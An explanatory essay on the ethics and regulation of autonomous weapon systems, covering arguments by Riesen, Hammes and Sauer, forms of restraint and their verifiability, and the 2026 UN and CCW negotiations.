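In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), which he summarised on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen extends Strawser's duty, arguing that states should also protect soldiers from unnecessary psychological and moral risk. Psychological risk includes trauma and depression, and moral risk is the danger of wrongfully killing someone and being guilty of it. Even a pilot flying a drone from Nevada faces both. Riesen concludes that a state should use autonomous weapons once they follow the laws of war as well as an average remotely controlled system does and, unlike Arkin, he does not require them to do better.

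To explain moral risk, Riesen imagines a strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of 11 people votes. Even if both are equally likely to be right, Riesen prefers the panel, because he thinks guilt is like pain, and it is better for a hundred people to bear one unit of pain each than for one person to bear a hundred. He argues that autonomous weapons would similarly spread the guilt for mistakes among designers, regulators and governments instead of leaving it with young soldiers.

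But people who bear only a small share of the guilt may be less careful. Riesen replies that shared responsibility cannot change how a machine behaves. It could still affect whether an engineer decides to run another month of tests, and that decision affects every copy of the weapon.

Riesen's other argument is that robots could spare lives on the other side. Soldiers often have to kill because trying to disarm or capture someone would be too dangerous. A robot can take that risk, since its destruction costs only money. He cites John Canning's proposal for a machine that targets weapons instead of people, so that a civilian who keeps a rifle for protection might be disarmed instead of killed. Riesen acknowledges that remotely controlled machines could do this too.

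He concludes that states should continue research on autonomous weapons, because a ban would leave "the possibility of large moral gains completely untapped". He does not claim that states should use these weapons all things considered. The possibility of such gains is a good reason not to ban all development, but it does not show that any particular weapon is ready. A state could forbid its forces to use autonomous weapons against people and still study how machines recognise surrender, although companies would probably invest less in a product they could not sell.

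### The outnumbered defender

Some supporters of autonomy argue that restraint also gets people killed. T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, writes in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023) that he can hardly imagine a less ethical decision than going to war and sacrificing citizens "without providing them with the weapons to win". His main example is Ukraine, which faces a larger army that jams its drones. By 2023 Ukraine had trained 10,000 drone pilots but had ordered 200,000 drones for that year. Hammes thinks that only autonomy would let an army use thousands of drones at once.

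This argument is morally powerful because the people who would be harmed by restraint did not choose the war. But it depends on what autonomy adds to terminal guidance, which still leaves the choice of target to the pilot. Letting drones choose targets is justified only if it saves more lives than terminal guidance alone, which is more plausible for long-range attacks.

The attacker can also buy autonomous weapons. If autonomy lets each side use every drone it can build, autonomy will help whichever side builds more, which may be the attacker.

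Hammes accepts that armies were right to refuse autonomous weapons when they had days or weeks to plan a strike on one person, and that they should still refuse them in such cases. He is also addressing the United States, which is not being invaded, though a state at peace may want to develop the weapons before it or an ally is attacked.

### Whether a state can undo its choice

A cautious government might reply to these arguments that it can end a delay but may be unable to give up autonomous weapons once it depends on them. An army that replaces its drone pilots will close the schools that trained them, and its commanders will plan for thousands of drones that the remaining staff could not fly. Rivals will respond with weapons that are hard to fight without autonomy. Another reason to decide early, according to Simpson and Müller, is that people find it easier to forgo a future benefit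 than to give up one they already have.

Suppose a weapon has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 40% chance of causing 1,000 extra deaths a year, and a year of testing would reveal which. A state that fields it immediately and cannot withdraw it should expect to save 400 lives over two years. A state that waits a year and fields it only if it works should expect to save 600, so waiting is better even though the weapon will probably save lives.

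But if the state could withdraw the weapon after a bad first year, fielding it immediately would be best, with 800 lives saved. The argument for delay therefore depends on how hard the weapon is to give up. It also assumes that the state uses the delay for testing or research, since otherwise it will know no more next year than it does now. The need for this work supports Riesen's opposition to banning development, but not a rush to deploy.

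States can give up weapons they have depended on, as many did with anti-personnel mines after using them for decades. They can also reverse that decision, and in 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning those mines because they felt threatened by Russia.

For a state under attack, however, delay can be just as irreversible. Suppose waiting a year also makes defeat five percentage points more likely, and defeat would cost 10,000 lives. That adds 500 expected deaths, so waiting would save only 100 lives overall, compared with 400 for fielding the weapon immediately. With these invented numbers, waiting is the worse choice if it raises the chance of defeat by more than two percentage points. No government could estimate that increase so precisely, but a state losing ground every week has good reason to think it exceeds a small threshold.

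The emergency justifies a particular weapon only if the defender can show that it makes defeat less likely. The emergency will also end, and a state that keeps training pilots during the war will find it easier to give up autonomous weapons afterwards, though it may have few people to spare for training.

### An interceptor, a weapon at sea and a swarm in a city

Critics often object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that this objection misunderstands the legal principle, which limits what soldiers may attack. How much a weapon must be able to distinguish therefore depends on where and against what soldiers use it.

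The case for autonomy is very strong for an interceptor that shoots down drones heading for a block of flats. If the state waits for more tests before using it, residents may die that night. A person may be too slow to approve each shot, and the argument from dignity does not apply because the targets are machines. The main danger is to friendly aircraft, as with the Patriot, and to people under falling debris. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since 2022, which removes much of the danger to airliners. The state can also usually return the interceptor to manual control when the attack ends.

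A weapon that finds and attacks warships on its own is harder to judge. Hammes points out that the United States fielded one, the CAPTOR mine, in 1979. Warships are easier to recognise than combatants, few civilians live at sea, and a submarine's crew may also have only a sonar contact to go on. A weaker navy could use such weapons to keep an invasion fleet away from its coast. But a mistake could sink a tanker or a neutral ship, and even a correct attack might kill 200 sailors in a crisis that their government was trying to end. Autonomy is easiest to defend in wartime, in an area that the state has warned civilian ships to avoid, and much harder to defend in a busy strait during peacetime.

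In a city, an anti-personnel swarm would have to tell a fighter without a uniform from a shopkeeper with a rifle, and recognise when the fighter has surrendered. Thousands of people who cannot leave would suffer from its mistakes. Arkin's hopes matter most here, because frightened soldiers can kill many civilians in street fighting. But this is also where it would be hardest for a machine to do better than soldiers, and hitting armoured vehicles doesn't show that it can.

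Even a defender retaking its own city has a weaker case for using the swarm than for using the interceptor. The people the swarm might wrongly kill are largely those the defender is trying to save, and the defender could use piloted drones instead, with or without terminal guidance. If jamming makes those drones useless and the alternative is shelling the city, a swarm that has passed a fair test might kill fewer people. A government that skipped the test would be using the city's residents to find out whether the swarm kills the wrong people.

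## Which forms of restraint are possible

A state can test its own weapons for as long as it likes and benefit whatever its rivals do. Other forms of restraint help a state only if its rivals also show restraint, so it needs a way to find out whether they have. The table compares six forms of restraint.

| Form of restraint | Main reasons for it | Does a state gain by adopting it alone? | Can others verify it? |
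| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and senior review | Accidents, responsibility gaps | Usually | Hardly, but the main benefits do not depend on it |
| Limits on target, area and duration | Accidents, harm to civilians | Often, at some military cost | Partly, from where and what the weapons hit |
| Human approval of attacks on people | Dignity, surrender, mercy | Depends on the enemy and on jamming | Very hard |
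| Human control of nuclear launch | False alarms, escalation | Yes, if its nuclear forces could survive an attack | Hardly |
| Agreement on handling incidents | Inadvertent escalation | A little | Mostly, because it covers visible behaviour |
| Prohibition | Objections in principle, spread to other users | Depends on what it gives up | Hard if only software separates legal from illegal weapons |

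### Testing and senior review

The United States adopted its review process for autonomous weapons without waiting for other countries. Before approving a weapon, senior officials check, among other things, that it can finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator for instructions.

A review like this mainly protects the country that carries it out. Asking early enough how a Patriot would classify a friendly aircraft descending toward its base might have saved two British airmen, and it would have required no agreement from Iraq. The drawback is delay, which matters little in peacetime but a great deal to a state that is losing territory.

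The process does less to reassure rivals, because they do not see the results and the US government can waive the review or rewrite the directive. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, ending in early September 2026, to update the directive, but it had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of reporting by The Washington Post. In his memorandum, Trump asked for both rigorous testing and rapid deployment, so an official could cite it to justify either keeping or dropping a second round of senior approval. A supplier's refusal, such as Anthropic's, is an even less dependable safeguard because an army can buy from someone else.

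### Limits on target, area and duration

Limits on where and how long a weapon may search reduce the harm from faults that testers missed. Suppose civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of a region at a rate of one an hour, and a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 it encounters. If it searches two square kilometres for ten minutes, the chance of a wrongful attack is about 1 in 3,000. If the same weapon, with the same software, searches 50 square kilometres for three days, it will encounter about 3,600 civilian vehicles, and the chance rises to 97%.

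A state that adopts such limits alone has fewer accidents, including some that would have killed its own troops. It also gives up some missions, since a weapon that may search for only ten minutes is nearly useless for finding a missile launcher that hides most of the day. Outsiders can partly check limits on area. Wreckage found 40 km outside a state's declared zone suggests that the state broke its limit, although a navigation fault could produce the same evidence.

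In August 2026 the ICRC also asked states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A tank is always a military object, whereas a requisitioned bus may not be. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), this restriction was in earlier drafts of the text that states were negotiating in Geneva, but was gone by the summer.

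Armies often need to attack things that are military targets only because of how the enemy is using them, such as a farmhouse with a machine gun in the attic. The ICRC's rule would still allow this if a person chose the farmhouse. The rule would therefore do little to hinder attacks on buildings, which don't move. It would be more of a hindrance against a civilian lorry carrying the enemy's ammunition through an area where jamming cuts the radio link.

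### Human approval of attacks on people

The ICRC's other main proposal is to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Armies could still attack soldiers, but a human would have to select them as targets.

The ICRC gives practical reasons for the ban. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Once the weapons exist, police forces might use them in situations where human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them. The arguments from dignity and mercy also support the ban, but someone who rejects them can still accept it for these practical reasons.

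Whether a state gains by adopting this rule unilaterally depends on the war. Waiting for approval is less dangerous against infantry than against missiles, which can travel several kilometres in a few seconds. But if jamming is constant, drones that need approval may be unable to attack infantry unless a pilot marks the target before the link fails. Ukraine could lose a trench as a result. A state at peace gives up much less, and can study the technology in the meantime.

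An officer who approved targets in two seconds each would satisfy the rule's wording but not its purpose.

### Why a drone's software is hard to inspect

A software update can change overnight what a drone is allowed to do without an operator, and the drone will look the same. An inspector who watches it wait for an operator's command therefore cannot know whether it will still wait the next day.

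Traditional arms control relied on things that inspectors could count. A satellite can photograph missile silos, and an inspector can watch a crew cut up a bomber. But inspectors can't tell whether drones are autonomous by counting them in a warehouse. Reading the software would help only if inspectors could also confirm that every drone runs the version they read. Armies also have good reason to keep that software secret, since an enemy could use it to find the drone's weaknesses. During the talks in September 2026, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

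In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested asking a state to prove, after a suspicious attack, that a person had ordered it. The state would then not have to prove that its drones are unable to act alone.

The control station would record the video the operator saw, who the operator was and when the order came. A computer would then calculate a hash of the record, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one pixel of the video. The state would keep the record secret but send the hash to a treaty organisation. If another country later questioned the attack, the state would hand over the record and inspectors would calculate the hash again. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the state deposited the hash.

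Depositing a hash of each attack record lets a state keep most of its attacks secret while preventing it from inventing a story months later. But a hash only shows that a record hasn't changed since it was deposited, so the record could have been false from the start. A state could have software generate a false operator's name and button press for each autonomous attack and deposit the hashes on time.

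Inspectors could audit records at random to deter states from faking them. If a state made 10,000 attacks and faked the records of 100, an audit of 50 records would have about a 40% chance of including a fake, and an audit of 300 would have about a 95% chance. But the inspectors would still have to recognise the fake. They could interview the operator or compare the video with other evidence, but this is slow, and few armies would allow it during a war.

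An operator could also approve 30 attacks in a minute without looking at any of them. A genuine record would at least provide evidence of this, because it would include the approval times. A state might also leave an attack out of the system. To detect this, someone would have to connect the wreckage to that state and notice that no hash existed for the attack.

The most serious weakness is that the records cover only the past. A state could follow the rules for ten years while its drones had an unused autonomous mode, then switch that mode on in the first hour of a war. Its rivals know this, so even perfect records would not remove their reason to prepare. The proposal is better suited to showing that an army behaved lawfully than to preventing a race.

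### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint political statement included no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control may be fairly reliable even without verification. If Horowitz is right about second-strike capability, a state whose nuclear forces could survive an attack does better with human control even if its rival cheats, so it does not need to check whether the rival is complying. The pledge is least dependable where leaders are not confident that their forces would survive.

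The pledge is also narrow. A president could comply with it by personally ordering a launch after software had detected the attack, estimated its size and recommended a response, all within six minutes. States have found it harder to agree on these earlier steps. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American vote did not necessarily contradict the statement from Peru, because the resolution covered much more than the decision to launch.

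### An agreement on incidents

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

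Horowitz and Scharre proposed something similar for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such an agreement could set out how close an uncrewed boat may come to a foreign warship, what signal it should give before changing course, and whom to call if the boat behaves strangely. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of some areas.

The main reason for such an agreement is the danger that two sides' machines will set each other off. Unlike the rules on human approval, these rules can work even if neither side knows anything about the other's software. A warship's crew can measure a drone's distance and see whether it gave the signal. If the drone repeatedly comes too close, the warship's navy can complain or stop keeping its own distance, so each side has an immediate reason to comply.

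A state can adopt some of these rules alone. It could order its drones to stay five kilometres from foreign warships, which would make an accidental battle less likely. But signals only work if the other side knows what they mean. And if the drones always give way, a rival could use its own boats to push them out of a strait. The 1972 agreement relied on officers who could recognise such behaviour and talk to each other by radio. Drones would need limits on how far they give way, and each side would still need someone to answer the radio.

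### Sauer's case for regulation

In *Stepping back from the brink* (2020), Frank Sauer argues that states should accept a legally binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, because the ethical and strategic risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh the military benefits. He thinks regulation is difficult because armies do not want to give up the military value of autonomy, and because autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, not a type of weapon that states can list and ban.

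A rule about human control can set different requirements for different weapons. It could allow a ship's gun to fire at missiles automatically under a crew's supervision but require a person to choose each target in a town. A ban on all weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would also prohibit the ship's gun, and few navies would agree to that.

A common military objection to a ban is that democracies with free newspapers and independent courts would obey it while their enemies cheated, leaving the democracies' armies to face faster weapons than their own. This objection is strongest for weapons that decide battles and that nobody can inspect. It also applies to the cases in the payoff model where a state loses more by showing restraint alone than by joining the race.

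A rule restricting autonomous weapons would bind only those who obey it, but this is also true of the rule against shooting prisoners, and armies keep that rule. They lose little by keeping it, and they don't want to be armies that shoot prisoners. How much they would lose by restricting autonomy depends on which weapons the rule covers. Under the ICRC's proposals, a state could still use autonomous weapons against an enemy's missiles, tanks and drones. It would give up autonomous attacks on people, where machines are least reliable and getting a person's approval takes the least time. An enemy that broke the rule would gain something, but a state that obeyed it could still defend itself against the enemy's machines at full speed.

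A treaty can also affect states that cheat. Companies in countries that obey it may stop selling components and software for banned weapons, and investors may avoid firms that make such weapons. Withholding supplies would work better for specialised targeting software than for cameras and small computers, which anyone can buy.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995, states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies came to depend on them, by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). China had already advertised such a weapon for sale, and the United States had been developing its own. The protocol does not provide for inspections, yet no army is known to have made these lasers a regular part of its forces.

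Armies gave up very little when blinding laser weapons were banned. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily, and they had many other ways to kill enemy soldiers. Lifelong blindness also horrified people. Autonomy is much more useful to armies than blinding lasers were, and many already use it in some form.

The laser ban depends on what the weapon's designers intended. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would be easy to evade, because a manufacturer could say that its drone is designed for remote control and merely happens to have an autonomous mode. Diplomats in Geneva considered this problem in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, said that their working description of an autonomous weapon depended on what a system "is capable of", not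 on its intended purpose or primary function. This closes the loophole, but it may also cover many drones whose owners never use the autonomous mode. It is less clear whether the description covers a drone that has a good enough camera and computer but would need new software to operate autonomously.

Landmines are a closer comparison, because armies had used them for decades and found them effective. In 1996 the CCW, which operates by consensus, only tightened its rules on mines. That October, Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and in December 1997 more than 120 of them signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

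Members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed tens of millions of mines. They could show each other this because people can count mines and blow them up. A state cannot prove in the same way that it has destroyed software, since it may have kept a copy.

Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia, the neighbour they feared, had never joined the treaty and had laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. This is good evidence for the military objection, because states that felt safe could accept the ban, but some gave it up when a neighbour not bound by it became more threatening.

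But around 160 states stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty also makes it harder to leave during a war, when a state most wants to, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face similar pressure, and a state could abandon it in practice much faster, since producing and laying a million mines takes months but updating the software on drones might take only a night.

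### The text of September 2026

The CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, ended without a conclusive agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2023 states gave a group of experts three years to draft elements of a possible instrument, without saying whether it would be binding. The group finished on 5 September 2026.

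The text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons includes a description of the weapons, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text "significantly watered down" but a sufficient basis for negotiations. The final version no longer covers the design and development of the weapons, and it refers only to international humanitarian law rather than international law in general. It also leaves out ethical considerations and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening it.

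IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. According to Adevărul's summary, their delegations pressed for changes behind closed doors for about 15 hours on the last day. Each had around ten lawyers, nearly double the number in many other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

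The text therefore keeps the principle of human control but drops the requirement for predictability, which would have given that principle practical meaning. An army could claim to exercise control and judgement when a commander activates a weapon in the morning, even if nobody checks which targets it selects in the afternoon. Requiring predictability would have limited such claims, because a commander can judge an attack in advance only if she knows roughly what the weapon will do.

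On the Thursday, In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate told the same session that the remaining work was largely technical, and that the text had to state existing law accurately for countries that belong to different treaties. The need for accuracy could justify rewording a legal rule, but it is a weaker reason for dropping a requirement that weapons be reliable, which the group could have presented as good practice.

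### The reasons states gave

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States prefers guidelines to a treaty because it thinks humanitarian law already provides a framework, and that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

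Delegates explained their positions at a preparatory meeting the following week, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in an automatic transcript. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. It accepted that humans should keep control but wanted each state to decide how. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different threats. The United States asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and for states to share voluntarily what they do in practice.

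Austria replied that after ten years, further discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. It wanted to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Le Poidevin reported that Brazil, Ireland and several African states also support a binding treaty, saying safeguards are needed to ensure meaningful human control. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that states should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

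Both sides agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is specific enough. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, for example, but does not specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long. The American request for more time to work out how the rules apply suggests that they are not yet clear. Guidelines could clarify them as well as a treaty could, and states could update guidelines more easily. But if Russia is right that each state should choose its own form of control, neither guidelines nor a treaty would give other countries much to rely on.

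Some states want a binding agreement but are flexible about how to get one. Switzerland, for example, would accept a combination of legal obligations and political commitments. This might suit the different kinds of restraint, since a ban on targeting people could be legally binding, while testing standards could remain political commitments because engineers will want to revise them.

### Votes in New York and the conference in November

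The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and large majorities there have supported action. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, but the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution that the ICRC described as calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate the weapons.

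Support for the resolutions has stayed almost level while their requests have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked for states' views and a report, whereas the 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). But the resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without being ready to accept a ban. As of September, only 76 states had said they supported negotiating a binding treaty, by Human Rights Watch's count.

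The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ended early on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to one. Under the consensus rule, any of the three could have blocked a treaty commitment alone.

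The conference gave the expert group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

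The experts are now supposed to develop an instrument, not just elements of one, but the new mandate doesn't resolve the main disagreement. The states that opposed a binding treaty in November can oppose one again in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more years to make plans that rely on the weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could move the negotiations elsewhere, as happened with landmines. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible forum, Anews reported. Even some states that want a treaty are wary of this. In September, South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate but warned against taking the subject out of the CCW, because it wants the major military powers to take part.

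No single state could block a treaty negotiated in the General Assembly, but the United States and Russia could decline to join it. A treaty without them would do little to slow the competition between them. It could still keep autonomous weapons that target people out of many other armies, and it would give its members a common rule for buying weapons and approving exports.
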